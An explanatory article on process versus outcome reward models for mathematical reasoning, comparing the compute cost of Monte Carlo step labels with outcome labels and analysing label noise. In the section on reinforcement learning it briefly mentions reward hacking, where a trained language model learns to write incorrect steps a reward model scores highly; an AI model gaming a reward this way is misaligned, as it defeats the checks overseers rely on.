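# The compute cost of Monte Carlo step labels compared with outcome labels, and whether fewer, better labels can offset it

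## Outcome labels, step labels and the models trained on them

A reward model is a neural network that scores another model's output. In work on mathematical reasoning, that output is a step-by-step solution to a problem, written by a language model. An *outcome reward model* predicts whether the solution reaches the correct final answer, while a *process reward model* scores every step.

Models can be trained on outcome labels or step labels, but outcome labels are much easier to get. When a problem has a known answer, a program can produce the outcome label by comparing that answer with the solution's. No such program can check a line of reasoning written in ordinary prose, so step labels have to come from people, another language model, or a sampling procedure that needs only the known answer but a great deal of computing. The practical question is whether sampled step labels add enough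 to outcome labels to justify the extra computing, and whether a smaller set of more accurate step labels could work as well.

### One solution, labelled twice

Take a small problem. A school buys 5 boxes of 12 pens, keeps 18 pens in the office and shares the rest equally among 3 classes. Each class already had 6 pens. How many does each class have now? The answer is 20. Suppose a language model writes:

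1. 5 × 12 = 60, so the school has 60 pens.
2. 60 − 18 = 42, so 42 pens go to the classes.
3. 42 ÷ 3 = 16, so each class gets 16 pens.
4. 16 + 6 = 22, so each class now has 22 pens.

Step 3 is wrong (it should give 14), so the final answer is 22 instead of 20 and the outcome label is 0. The first three step labels are 1, 1, 0. Step 4 is harder to label because it adds correctly but uses the wrong number from step 3. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), which named the two kinds of model, labels a step 1 if all the steps so far are correct. Under that rule, the solution's step labels are 1, 1, 0, 0.

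The outcome model is slightly older. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, called it a verifier and trained it on nothing but whether each solution reached the right final answer. They noted that some solutions get there by flawed reasoning and so collect a 1 they do not deserve. Write $y$ for the outcome label and $r$ for the model's score, a number between 0 and 1. The training loss is the usual cross-entropy:

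$$L_{\text{outcome}} = -\left( y \log r + (1-y)\log(1-r) \right)$$

For a process model, let the solution have $K$ steps, let $y_i$ and $r_i$ be the label and score of step $i$, and let $A$ be the set of steps that carry a label. Then

$$L_{\text{process}} = -\sum_{i \in A} \left( y_i \log r_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-r_i) \right)$$

with an average over the training set in either case. ($K$ depends on formatting as much as on mathematics, because researchers usually split a solution at its line breaks.)

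Some invented scores show the difference. An outcome model that gives the pen solution 0.7 incurs a loss of −log 0.3, or about 1.20. A process model that gives the first three steps 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 incurs about 1.24, and nearly three quarters of that comes from step 3, where the mistake is. The outcome model's loss isn't tied to any step, so the model has to learn from many solutions which steps tend to go with failure. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, call this the credit-assignment problem and consider it worst on hard problems, where most solutions contain an error and one more label of 0 adds little information.

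An outcome model can produce more than one number per solution. The verifier of Cobbe and colleagues makes a prediction after every token, with the same target each time, and the outcome model of Uesato and colleagues makes one after every step. Halfway through a solution, such a model estimates the chance that the finished solution will be correct. Outcome models and models trained on step labels can therefore share an architecture and differ in their labels.

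### Three sources of step labels

The most direct way to get step labels is to ask people. Uesato and colleagues showed annotators a problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and asked them to mark the first step with a major mistake. They collected 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions to grade-school problems. A major mistake could be a false statement or a step that would have to be undone to reach the correct answer, so even these human labels depend partly on where a step leads.

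The standard human-labelled dataset is PRM800K, which Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI released in 2023. It holds about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems. A model based on GPT-4 wrote the solutions. Labellers saw the correct final answer but no worked solution, and marked each step positive (correct, and it makes progress), neutral (correct and reasonable, but no progress) or negative (anything else). To join the main phase, they had to agree with the researchers at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions.

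For most of PRM800K, the researchers picked solutions that ended in a wrong answer but that their best process model at the time scored highly, reasoning that the model had to be wrong about at least one step in each. The dataset is therefore not a random sample of model output, and only about 14% of the labelled solutions are correct to the end, although about 73% of the steps are correct. The team also moved 4,500 problems from MATH's test set into the training data, leaving 500 for testing, which later papers call MATH500.

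Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, did without annotators. They borrowed an idea from Monte Carlo tree search, a method that game-playing programs use to judge a position by playing it out many times, and defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. The procedure is short:

1. Cut the solution off after step $i$.
2. Give the problem and those first $i$ steps to a language model, the *completer*, and have it write $T$ completions, each running to a final answer.
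3. Compare each of the $T$ answers with the known one.
4. Set the *hard label* to 1 if any completion succeeded and to 0 otherwise. Set the *soft label* to the fraction that succeeded.
5. Do the same for the next step.

In symbols, if the completions from step $i$ give answers $a_1, \dots, a_T$ and the correct answer is $a^*$, the soft label is

$$y_i^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} \mathbb{1}(a_j = a^*)$$

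and the hard label is 1 exactly when this is above zero. For the pen problem with $T = 3$, and with made-up completions, the labels might come out like this:

| Step | Answers of the three completions | Hard label | Soft label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 5 × 12 = 60 | 20, 20, 26 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 2. 60 − 18 = 42 | 20, 20, 20 | 1 | 1 |
| 3. 42 ÷ 3 = 16 | 22, 22, 22 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. 16 + 6 = 22 | none needed, the solution has ended on 22 | 0 | 0 |

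The 26 comes from a completion that left out the pens in the office. Step 1 is correct but gets a soft label of 2/3 because the completer made a mistake later. If one completion from step 3 had redone the division correctly, step 3 would have had a hard label of 1 despite being wrong. So the labels are noisy, and they also take a lot of compute because nearly every step needs $T$ completions.

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a reward model, which judges whether the current step is correct, from a *value model*, which estimates the chance of eventual success. Monte Carlo labels measure the chance of eventual success, even when the model trained on them is called a reward model. This makes them similar to outcome labels. An outcome label is in effect a Monte Carlo label with $T = 1$, shared by all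 $K$ steps, because the part of a solution after step $i$ is itself one completion from step $i$, written by the model that wrote the solution. Monte Carlo labeling instead samples several new completions from each step.

Wang and colleagues sampled eight completions per step and trained on the hard labels, mostly for convenience, because a hard label can be one of two special tokens, so the model needs no new parts. Zhang and colleagues, of Alibaba's Qwen team, also sampled eight. They kept cross-entropy for hard labels, and for soft labels they used the squared error $(r_i - y_i)^2$, which treats the label as a quantity to estimate.

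The remaining source is a *model judge*, a language model prompted to read a solution and report which step, if any, is wrong. Zhang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model with 72 billion parameters, to check their solutions. For the pen problem, a competent judge would answer "step 3", which gives the labels 1, 1, 0. Unlike the completer, the judge evaluates the step itself rather than what might follow from it. However, the accuracy of its labels is limited by its mathematical ability, whereas the sampling procedure checks completions against a known answer.

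### What to do after the first error

Most of this work discards the steps after the first wrong one, usually because their labels would be ambiguous. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a solution that computes x = 2 instead of x = 3 and then does valid algebra with the 2. Two careful annotators could reasonably label that algebra differently. Step 4 of the pen solution is ambiguous in the same way. Zhang and colleagues delete every step after the first one labeled 0 to avoid confusing the model in training.

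Lightman and colleagues had other reasons for stopping at the first mistake. It keeps the human work manageable, since anyone judging whether a solution is sound has to look for its first mistake anyway. It also makes for a cleaner comparison between outcome and step labels, because the two then carry the same information except that, on an incorrect solution, the step labels also give the location of the first mistake.

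Under this convention a labelled solution reduces to a single number $j$, the position of the first error, with $j = K + 1$ if there is none. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, write the training objective that way, as the log-probability of the right $j$:

$$\log p(j) = \sum_{i<j} \log r_i + \log(1 - r_j)$$

where the last term drops out if there is no error. This is the process loss from above with the sign reversed and the sum cut off at step $j$.

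The convention is not universal. Uesato and colleagues label the later steps 0 instead of dropping them, and the loss in *Math-Shepherd* runs over all $K$ steps. A more serious objection comes from Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*: current reasoning models often notice a mistake and fix it, and then the first error does not settle the fate of the solution. Their model estimates for each step a probability $\alpha_i$ that it breaks a valid line of reasoning and a probability $\beta_i$ that it repairs a broken one. The probability that the reasoning is valid after step $i$ is then

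$$p_i = p_{i-1}(1-\alpha_i) + (1-p_{i-1})\beta_i, \qquad p_0 = 1$$

The first-error view is the special case in which repair is impossible, so every $\beta_i$ is zero and $p_i$ is the product of the terms $(1-\alpha)$ up to that step.

The objection matters for long solutions that often revise earlier steps, but not for a four-line solution that never does. It is also hard to address with existing data. Gan and colleagues take their step labels from PRM800K, where labelling mostly ends at the first negative step, so their model must learn how errors are repaired largely from the outcome labels also used in training.

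### What the scores are used for

The oldest use of these models is choosing among candidate solutions. Cobbe and colleagues sampled 100 solutions to each test problem and returned the one their verifier ranked highest. A process model can do the same once its step scores are combined into one number, but researchers disagree somewhat about how to combine them. Lightman and colleagues multiply the scores to get the probability that every step is correct, while Wang and colleagues take the lowest score. Zhang and colleagues argue that neither method makes sense for a model trained on Monte Carlo labels, because each score already predicts the final result, the predictions overlap, and the last one takes the whole solution into account. For such a model, they recommend using only the final step's score.

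Scores can also guide a solution while the generator is still writing it. In beam search, the program keeps several partial solutions, extends each by a step, scores the extensions and drops the weak ones. Uesato and colleagues used a greedy version to produce training samples. They generated 96 candidates for the next step, kept the best, and repeated this until an answer appeared. Step-level scores are attractive here because the search has to choose between solutions that do not yet have an answer to check.

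The other large use is reinforcement learning, where the language model itself is trained to earn a high score. An outcome reward comes only at the end of an attempt. Gan and colleagues point out that if every attempt at a problem fails, methods that compare the attempts with one another get no training signal. A process model gives a reward after each step. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets the reward for step $i$ to $\log r_i$, so the rewards add up to the logarithm of the product score that Lightman and colleagues use for ranking. The risk is *reward hacking*, in which the language model can learn to write incorrect steps that the reward model scores highly.

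### Two yardsticks

Researchers measure reward models mainly in two ways. One is **best-of-N**, in which they sample N solutions to each test problem from a fixed generator, have the reward model pick one, and check its final answer. The score is the percentage of problems on which the picked answer is right. Zhang and colleagues use N = 8, while Wang and colleagues use 256. The baseline is majority voting, which returns the most common answer among the N solutions and needs no reward model. The highest possible score is the percentage of problems for which at least one of the N solutions has the right answer. Best-of-N checks only final answers, so a solution that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning counts as a success.

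**ProcessBench** tests whether a model can find the mistake in a math solution. Zheng and colleagues collected 3,400 solutions by twelve open models to problems from GSM8K (grade school), MATH, and OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH (both Olympiad level). Annotators with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics marked the first wrong step in each solution or marked the solution as correct. The team consulted up to five annotators per solution until three agreed, and discarded about 30% of solutions for lack of agreement. Solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step count as flawed.

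A model under test must name the first wrong step or declare the solution free of errors. Let $a$ be its accuracy on flawed solutions, where only the exact step counts, and $b$ its accuracy on correct ones. ProcessBench F1 is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

(The more familiar F1 score is instead the harmonic mean of precision and recall.) The formula gives a model a low score if either $a$ or $b$ is low. A model that marks everything as correct has $a = 0$ and $b = 1$ and scores 0, where a plain average would give it 0.5. One with $a = 0.4$ and $b = 0.9$ scores about 0.55. In the test, a process model's answer is the first step whose score falls below a cut-off.

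## What Monte Carlo step labels cost

Neither test compares outcome labels and Monte Carlo labels fairly unless it accounts for the compute each requires, because the same amount of compute produces far more outcome labels. An outcome label takes almost no compute, since a program only has to check the final answer. *Athena* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on reward models for problems with images, used the open-source package math-verify to label solutions to about 600,000 problems this way. The check needs no further text from any language model, so almost all the compute for an outcome-labelled solution goes into generating the solution. Monte Carlo labelling also requires compute to generate the completions.

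### From completions to tokens

The simplest measure of compute is the number of completions. For a solution of $K$ steps with $T$ completions from each, the completer generates $T \times K$ completions, and *Athena* gives $T \times K$ as the factor by which the compute exceeds that of outcome labels. Strictly, the number of completions is $T(K-1)$, since the solution's own answer settles the label of the last step. *Math-Shepherd* labelled about 440,000 solutions, so at eight completions per step, each additional step in the average solution added about 3.5 million completions.

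But $T \times K$ overstates the cost because it counts every completion as a whole solution, when a completion contains only the steps that remain. In the pen problem, with four steps and $T = 3$, each completion from step 1 adds about three steps, each from step 2 about two, and each from step 3 about one. That makes 3 × (3 + 2 + 1) = 18 steps of new text, compared with 48 in the twelve full solutions that $T \times K$ counts.

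In general, let the solution have $R$ tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) and let its steps be equally long. After step $i$, a fraction $(K-i)/K$ of the solution remains, so the completions contain

$$C = T\sum_{i=1}^{K-1}\frac{K-i}{K}\,R = \frac{T R (K-1)}{2}$$

tokens. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, use the slightly simpler $TRK/2$, which also charges for completions from the last step. For solutions of more than a few steps the two are close, and both come to about half of what $T \times K$ suggests.

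The first half of the steps takes about three quarters of the tokens, because completions from early steps are longer. Sampling only up to the first wrong step therefore saves fewer tokens than the number of skipped steps would suggest, unless the error comes early.

Longer solutions are disproportionately expensive. If each step has $s$ tokens, then $R = sK$ and

$$C = \frac{T s K (K-1)}{2}$$

which grows with the square of $K$. A solution with twice as many steps of the same size has twice as many places to sample from, and on average twice as much left to write at each. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff Tokens*, derive the same expression for the extreme case where every token counts as a step. Gonzàlez i Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, who sample at regular intervals, find that the number of completions grows in proportion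 to a solution's length and the number of tokens with its square. Neither paper trains a reward model on the results. Both use the completions to follow how a model's likely answer shifts in the course of a solution, but the sampling is the same.

If the same text is split into more steps, the compute grows in proportion to $K$ instead. Splitting a solution into 20 steps rather than 10 raises it from $4.5\,TR$ to $9.5\,TR$. Since researchers usually split at line breaks, a model that writes shorter paragraphs can double the compute needed for labelling, even if its solutions contain no more mathematics.

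Both Ko and colleagues and Gonzàlez i Català and colleagues state the assumption behind all these formulas, that a completion is about as long as the remainder it replaces. This is reasonable when the completer also wrote the solution and the solution is correct so far. It is less reliable after a wrong step, because the completer may notice the mistake and start again, or ramble. *DLER* (2025), a paper on making reasoning models more concise, gives an idea of the possible gap. A 7-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averaged 245 steps on its correct answers to AIME-24, a set of American competition problems, and 736 on its incorrect ones. Part of that difference must come from harder problems producing both longer and worse answers, so it doesn't directly measure completions from wrong steps. Length limits can make completions shorter instead. Ko and colleagues let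 the original solutions to AIME 2025 problems run to 8,192 tokens but cut completions off at 4,096.

### The bill for ordinary solutions

Duan and colleagues supply the averages needed to put numbers on this. They generated just over a million solutions to problems from NuminaMath, a large public collection, using the 7- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Math. The average solution had 8.845 steps and 625 tokens. At eight completions per step, $TRK/2$ gives

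$$\frac{8 \times 625 \times 8.845}{2} \approx 22{,}100$$

tokens of completions. With the solution itself included, a Monte Carlo labelled solution takes about 22,700 tokens and an outcome-labelled one takes 625, a ratio of roughly 36. The formula with $K-1$ gives 19,600 tokens of completions and a ratio of 32. Counting completions as full solutions would have given 71.

These figures are probably a little low because they come from multiplying two averages. Longer solutions tend to have more steps, and they account for most of the true total. For example, two solutions with 70-token steps, one with 5 steps and the other with 15, average 10 steps and 700 tokens. From those averages, the formula gives 28,000 tokens of completions per solution, but the two solutions need 7,000 and 63,000, an average of 35,000.

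Zhang and colleagues labelled 860,000 solutions with eight completions per step. They did not release the data, so Duan and colleagues used their own averages to estimate that the completions took about 1.9 × 10¹⁰ tokens. By the same averages, writing the solutions took about 5.4 × 10⁸ tokens.

Zhang and colleagues also had a model judge read every solution. Duan and colleagues estimate the tokens this took based on QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, whose verdicts on Duan and colleagues' own solutions averaged 1,920 tokens. At that length, the judge adds about 1.7 × 10⁹ tokens, less than a tenth of what the completions took. Duan and colleagues labelled their own training set with QwQ-32B alone, which by the same calculation took 1.2 × 10⁹ tokens for 624,000 solutions. Their estimate leaves out the tokens used to write the solutions. This omission is minor compared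 with 19 billion tokens of completions, but it matters for their own method, because writing the pool of over a million solutions they selected from took more than half as many tokens as judging the ones they kept.

### Long reasoning traces

A solution of nine steps and 625 tokens is short for a current model. Reasoning models write long traces in which they try approaches, check results and backtrack. For a trace of 100 steps and 10,000 tokens, eight completions per step take about 4 million tokens, or 400 times the length of the trace. Labelling this trace takes as many tokens as labelling about 180 of the shorter solutions.

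Published counts from 2025 and 2026 range from below this example to well above it. *DLER* splits traces at blank lines, much as reward-model researchers do, and reports an average of 461 steps for the DeepSeek-R1 model on AIME-24. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) splits traces into sentences and reports an average of 144 for a 14-billion-parameter relative of that model on ten hard MATH problems. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on evaluating written reasoning, gives average lengths for several models, also in sentences. The last two columns below apply $TRK/2$ to these averages with $T = 8$.

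| Solutions | Steps or sentences | Tokens | Tokens of completions | Multiple of solution length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math on NuminaMath (Duan and colleagues) | 8.8 | 625 | 22,000 | 35 |
| gpt-oss-120b (*TRACE*) | 30 | 503 | 60,000 | 120 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking (*TRACE*) | 117 | 2,257 | 1.1 million | 470 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B after training for brevity (*DLER*) | 118 | 3,230 | 1.5 million | 470 |
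| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B (Bogdan and colleagues) | 144 | 4,208 | 2.4 million | 580 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B on AIME-24 (*DLER*) | 461 | 13,241 | 24 million | 1,840 |

The two *DLER* rows illustrate the square law. Training for brevity made the traces about four times shorter in both steps and tokens, which cut the compute needed to label them by a factor of 16, while accuracy stayed about the same. Labelling compute also varies widely within the original model's output. At 34 tokens per step, a correct answer of 245 steps would need about 8 million tokens of completions, and an incorrect one of 736 steps about 74 million. This is a problem for anyone building a training set, because incorrect solutions are the most likely to contain the mistakes a process model has to learn.

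Some researchers have used this much compute, though for few traces. Bogdan and colleagues sampled 100 completions per sentence for 20 traces, which by the formula comes to about 30 million tokens per trace. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes a search that evaluates partial solutions by sampling completions, and estimates that a single training example can take up to 20 million tokens and cost as much as hundreds of dollars.

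Bigger steps need less compute. Cutting a 10,000-token trace into 10 segments instead of 100 reduces the sampling from 4 million tokens to 360,000. But the labels then show only that something went wrong somewhere in a thousand tokens, and they miss any mistake that the model made and repaired within one segment. Ko and colleagues found this problem on a much finer scale when looking for single tokens at which the chance of success drops sharply. Sampling at every fourth token caught only 41% of the drops found by sampling at every token, partly because the chance of success often recovered before the next cut. Whole steps may well behave better than four-token chunks, but coarser labels still lose some of the detail that was the reason for labelling steps. Other methods keep the steps as they are and sample from fewer of them. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated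 Process Supervision* (2024), for example, uses a binary search to find the first error.

### Tokens, operations and GPU-hours

Counting tokens works well as long as the same model writes everything. It misleads when models of different sizes do the work, because a token from a large model takes more computing. The usual approximation, which *SPRM* (2026) uses to price Monte Carlo labels, is

$$\text{operations} = 2 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{tokens}$$

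where an operation is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. (For a model that uses only part of its network on each token, only the active parameters count.)

Model size also matters when comparing completions with a model judge, but Duan and colleagues compare the two only in tokens. On their averages, a judge writes 1,920 tokens per solution and a completer writes 22,100, about 11.5 times as many. If the judge has 32 billion parameters and the completer 7 billion, these averages imply about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ operations for the judge and 3.1 × 10¹⁴ for the completer, a calculation Duan and colleagues do not make. The judge then needs only about 2.5 times fewer operations. With the same token counts and the same 7-billion-parameter completer, the two would need equal compute if the judge had about 80 billion parameters, not far above the 72 billion of the judge that Zhang and colleagues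 used. Against a 72-billion-parameter completer, the 32-billion-parameter judge would need about 26 times fewer operations.

The formula counts the tokens a model processes as input as well as those it generates. To continue from step $i$, the completer first has to process the problem and the first $i$ steps. If it does so afresh for every completion, each one takes as much compute as processing the problem and a whole solution, because the completer processes the earlier steps and generates the rest. The factor is then close to $T \times K$ after all, so *Athena*'s figure is about right for the number of operations in a system that reuses no earlier computation.

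*Prefix caching* avoids most of that reading. The software that runs the model keeps the intermediate results for text the model has already processed, so all $T$ completions from a step can share them, and the next step only extends them. *SPRM* estimates 49,152 tokens for 32 completions without such sharing, given a prompt of 1,024 tokens and a solution of 512. Sharing the prompt would reduce the total to 17,408. Papers that estimate the compute for Monte Carlo labels rarely mention caching, although it can reduce the operation count by a factor of two or more.

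Caching does not shorten the completions, however, and generating them is the slow part. A model processes a whole prompt in parallel but generates tokens one at a time, so GPU-hours (the number of graphics processors multiplied by the hours they run) do not follow directly from the number of operations. Gonzàlez i Català and colleagues write that running time depends on model size, batching (how many completions a processor handles at once), hardware and completion length. The *Math-Shepherd* team named the compute needed for completions as a limitation of their method and hoped that faster inference would ease it. They mentioned vLLM, a program for running many requests efficiently, and speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for a larger one to check. Both speed up ordinary solutions as well as completions, so they do little to change the compute ratio between the two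 kinds of label.

Ko and colleagues sampled 64 completions at every token of 1,610 solutions, using seven models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. This took about 4,047 A100 GPU-hours, even though they stopped working on a solution once its chance of success had stayed at zero for 20 tokens in a row. The average was 0.56 GPU-hours for a solution to a grade-school problem, 3 for one from MATH500 and 7.5 for one from AIME 2025. Training a process model doesn't require labels for every token, but the thirteenfold increase from grade-school to competition problems fits what the formulas predict for longer solutions.

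The gap between completions and a judge can also look quite different in GPU-hours. *PAIR* (2026) estimates the compute for both in language models that act over many turns, where a completion means running the rest of the task. A reinforcement-learning run that needs about 770,000 step rewards would take roughly 107 GPU-hours with a model judge, plus the judge's usage fees, and thousands of GPU-hours with four completions per step. These estimates are for agent tasks, where a completion takes 5 to 25 seconds, and don't apply to short mathematical solutions.

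Monte Carlo completions are most burdensome in reinforcement learning, because the model being trained keeps changing and its new solutions need new rewards. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites measurements in which writing solutions already takes between 70% and over 90% of the time in a training step. If the share is 70% and Monte Carlo labelling multiplies that writing time by 36, each training step takes about 25 times as long. Training a process reward model avoids this because the completions are generated only once, for its training data, and the trained model then scores each new solution in a single pass.

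### What the same budget buys

Training the reward model takes additional compute with either kind of label. A training pass over a token takes about three times as many operations as reading it, because training also involves calculating how to adjust each parameter. So if the reward model is the same size as the model that wrote the solution, one training pass over the solution takes about three times as much compute as writing it did.

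It is easiest to do the accounts with the cost of writing one solution as the unit. On Duan and colleagues' averages, with models of equal size and cached prefixes, they look like this:

| | Outcome label | Monte Carlo labels |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the solution | 1 | 1 |
| Completions | 0 | 35 |
| One training pass | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 4 | 39 |

Without counting training, one solution with Monte Carlo labels takes as much compute as about 36 with outcome labels. Including training lowers the ratio to about 10, because the extra outcome-labelled solutions also have to be trained on. The ratio in GPU-hours probably lies between the two, since training processes whole solutions in parallel and uses the hardware more efficiently than generating them does. A smaller dataset can also reduce the compute for producing labelled solutions and the compute for training by different amounts, and *Athena*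 reports these savings separately.

The rate depends on what data a team already has. A team with many solutions to problems with known answers can label them all by outcome using almost no compute, so every completion sampled for step labels adds to the compute it needs. If the team has few problems, it may have little use for 36 more solutions to each. *Math-Shepherd* sampled up to 30 solutions per problem and had to remove duplicates.

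Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Step-DPO*, treat this as a choice between more solutions and more completions. They estimate that the work of labelling $M$ solutions grows as $MTK$ with Monte Carlo sampling, but only as $M$ without it. They generated 32 solutions to each problem and gave every step the outcome label of its solution. They report that a process model trained on these labels performed reasonably well, and they attribute this to the variety of the solutions. At Duan and colleagues' average solution length, 32 solutions take 20,000 tokens, slightly fewer than Monte Carlo labels for one solution.

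Most comparisons in this literature give both reward models the same solutions and change only the labels. This isolates what the step labels add, but it gives the Monte Carlo side many times more compute. In reinforcement learning, *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) is an exception, with compute-matched runs that took about 1,320 GPU-hours. For reward models trained on solutions like Duan and colleagues', a comparison at equal generation compute would set 10,000 solutions with Monte Carlo labels against about 360,000 with outcome labels, or about 100,000 if the budget also covers training. For traces of 100 steps, the same 10,000 would be compared with about 4 million.

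## What Monte Carlo labels get wrong and what more sampling can repair

A Monte Carlo label estimates the chance $p$ that the completer succeeds from a given step, rather than whether the step is correct. Correctness depends only on the step and what comes before it, but $p$ also depends on the completer, so two completers can produce different labels for the same step.

A completer can recover from a wrong step, as an example in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows. The problem is to find the sum of the smallest and largest prime factors of 10101. The solution correctly factors 10101 as 3 × 7 × 481, but then treats 481 as prime and gives the answer as 484. The correct answer is 40, because 481 = 13 × 37. A completer that continues from the false claim can still reach 40 if it happens to test 481 for divisors, and one such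 completion makes the hard label 1. A process model that Xie and colleagues trained on hard labels gave the false claim a score of 0.89.

The opposite case is a sound step from which the completer cannot reach the right answer. Suppose the problem asks how many ways 24 dominoes can cover a 6-by-8 board, and the solution starts by correctly setting up a column-by-column count. A small model could easily make a mistake in the long calculation on all eight attempts, and the correct setup would then be labeled 0. This probably happens often on difficult problems. In ProcessBench, a 7-billion-parameter model that Zhang and colleagues trained on hard labels accepted 90% of the correct solutions to grade-school problems, but only 28% of the correct solutions to OlympiadBench problems.

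In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) compared Monte Carlo labels with the human labels in ProcessBench and found both mistakes. Completers placed the first error too early mainly on problems they seldom solved, and a strong completer placed it too late mainly on problems it usually solved.

### Sampling error and completer bias

Let $c$ be 1 if a step is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let $y$ be its soft label. The label's error has two parts:

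$$y - c = (y - p) + (p - c)$$

The first part is *sampling error*, the gap between the observed fraction of successes and the true chance $p$. The second is *completer bias*, the gap between that chance and the correctness of the step. If the $T$ completions are independent, the soft label has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{T}}$$

At $p = 0.5$, the standard error of a label is 0.18 with eight completions, and halving it takes 32. Comparing neighbouring steps is harder because both labels are noisy. If a step lowers the chance of success from 0.6 to 0.4, the drop is smaller than the standard error of the difference, which is about 0.24 with eight completions per step. It takes 48 completions per step to make the drop twice the standard error.

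More completions do nothing about $p - c$. The average squared error of a soft label is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{T} + (p-c)^2$$

For a wrong step with $p = 0.3$, the expected squared error is 0.116 at $T = 8$ and 0.093 at $T = 64$. Sampling eight times as much removes about a fifth of the error, and further sampling cannot reduce it below 0.09.

Hard labels behave worse. The chance that at least one completion succeeds is

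$$1 - (1-p)^T$$

which approaches 1 for any step from which success is possible at all. With $p = 0.05$, it is 34% at eight completions and 56% at sixteen. If the step is sound, the extra samples help. If it is wrong, they make the label more lenient. An invented dataset shows how the two effects combine. Suppose 80% of steps are sound, each with $p = 0.3$, and 20% are wrong, each with $p = 0.05$:

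| Completions per step | Sound steps labelled 1 | Wrong steps labelled 1 | All labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 76% | 19% | 77% |
| 8 | 94% | 34% | 89% |
| 16 | 99.7% | 56% | 89% |
| 32 | nearly 100% | 81% | 84% |
| 64 | nearly 100% | 96% | 81% |

Accuracy rises while the extra completions are still rescuing sound steps, then falls once there are few left to rescue.

### How accurate the labels are in practice

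The *Math-Shepherd* team saw a decline of this kind when they compared Monte Carlo labels with their own hand labels for 160 steps from solutions to grade-school problems. With a 70-billion-parameter completer, hard labels were 86% accurate at four completions per step and became less accurate with more. The team attributed this to more false positives in larger samples. Soft labels kept getting closer to the hand labels as the number of completions grew. On easy problems, a good completer usually succeeds from sound steps and fails from wrong ones, so bias is small and most of the remaining error is sampling error, which more completions can reduce.

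The sample of 160 steps is small, so the 86% has a margin of about five points either way, and grade-school problems are the favourable case. The team found that labels were clearly worse when the completer had not seen the test questions in training, and concluded that completers should learn the questions beforehand. That should improve the labels on sound steps, but it could also make the completer more likely to recover from wrong ones, since a completer that has partly memorised the answer depends less on the steps it was given.

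The labels are much less accurate on harder problems. Xie and colleagues checked hard labels from seven Qwen completers, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, against human labels in PRM800K. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 67%. The accuracy and F1 figures imply a fairly even mix of correct and wrong steps, so giving every step the same label would have been 50% to 60% accurate. Larger completers did not produce more accurate labels. The 32-billion-parameter completer reached 63%, while a 1.5-billion-parameter one specialised in mathematics reached 67%. PRM800K is a severe test because it contains many convincing wrong solutions, but a process model most needs to learn to recognise convincing mistakes.

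### Stricter thresholds and soft labels

Zhang and colleagues found that requiring more than one success for a positive label, an obvious remedy for lucky recoveries, made results worse. Using 3 million solutions with eight completions per step, they raised the threshold for a positive label from zero to 7/8 in steps of 1/8, and both best-of-8 accuracy and ProcessBench F1 fell as it rose. Counting any success as positive worked best, and they recommend it to anyone who has to rely on Monte Carlo labels.

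Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, found the same pattern in visual reasoning, using 565,000 solutions with 16 completions per step. The scores below are F1 for classifying single steps against human labels, a different measure from ProcessBench F1.

| Labels used in training | InternVL2.5-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Positive if any completion succeeds | 65.1 | 65.6 |
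| Positive if more than one succeeds | 64.3 | 65.3 |
| Positive if more than two succeed | 63.0 | 62.7 |
| Soft labels | 61.5 | 62.2 |

This is a little surprising, because Li and colleagues also argue that steps with very few successes act like flipped labels and harm training. Such steps are probably a mix of wrong steps followed by a lucky recovery and sound steps in hard problems, and a stricter threshold relabels both. In the invented dataset above, requiring two successes out of eight catches nearly all the wrong steps but also rejects a quarter of the sound ones, so overall accuracy drops from 89% to 78%.

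With 64 completions and a threshold of ten successes, more than 99% of the labels in that dataset would be right. A large budget and a strict threshold could therefore work well together if sound and wrong steps had clearly different chances of success, but across real problems those chances overlap. A sound step in an Olympiad problem may have $p = 0.05$, while a wrong step in an easy problem may have $p = 0.6$ because the completer quickly corrects the mistake. More sampling estimates both values more precisely, but the wrong step still has the higher one.

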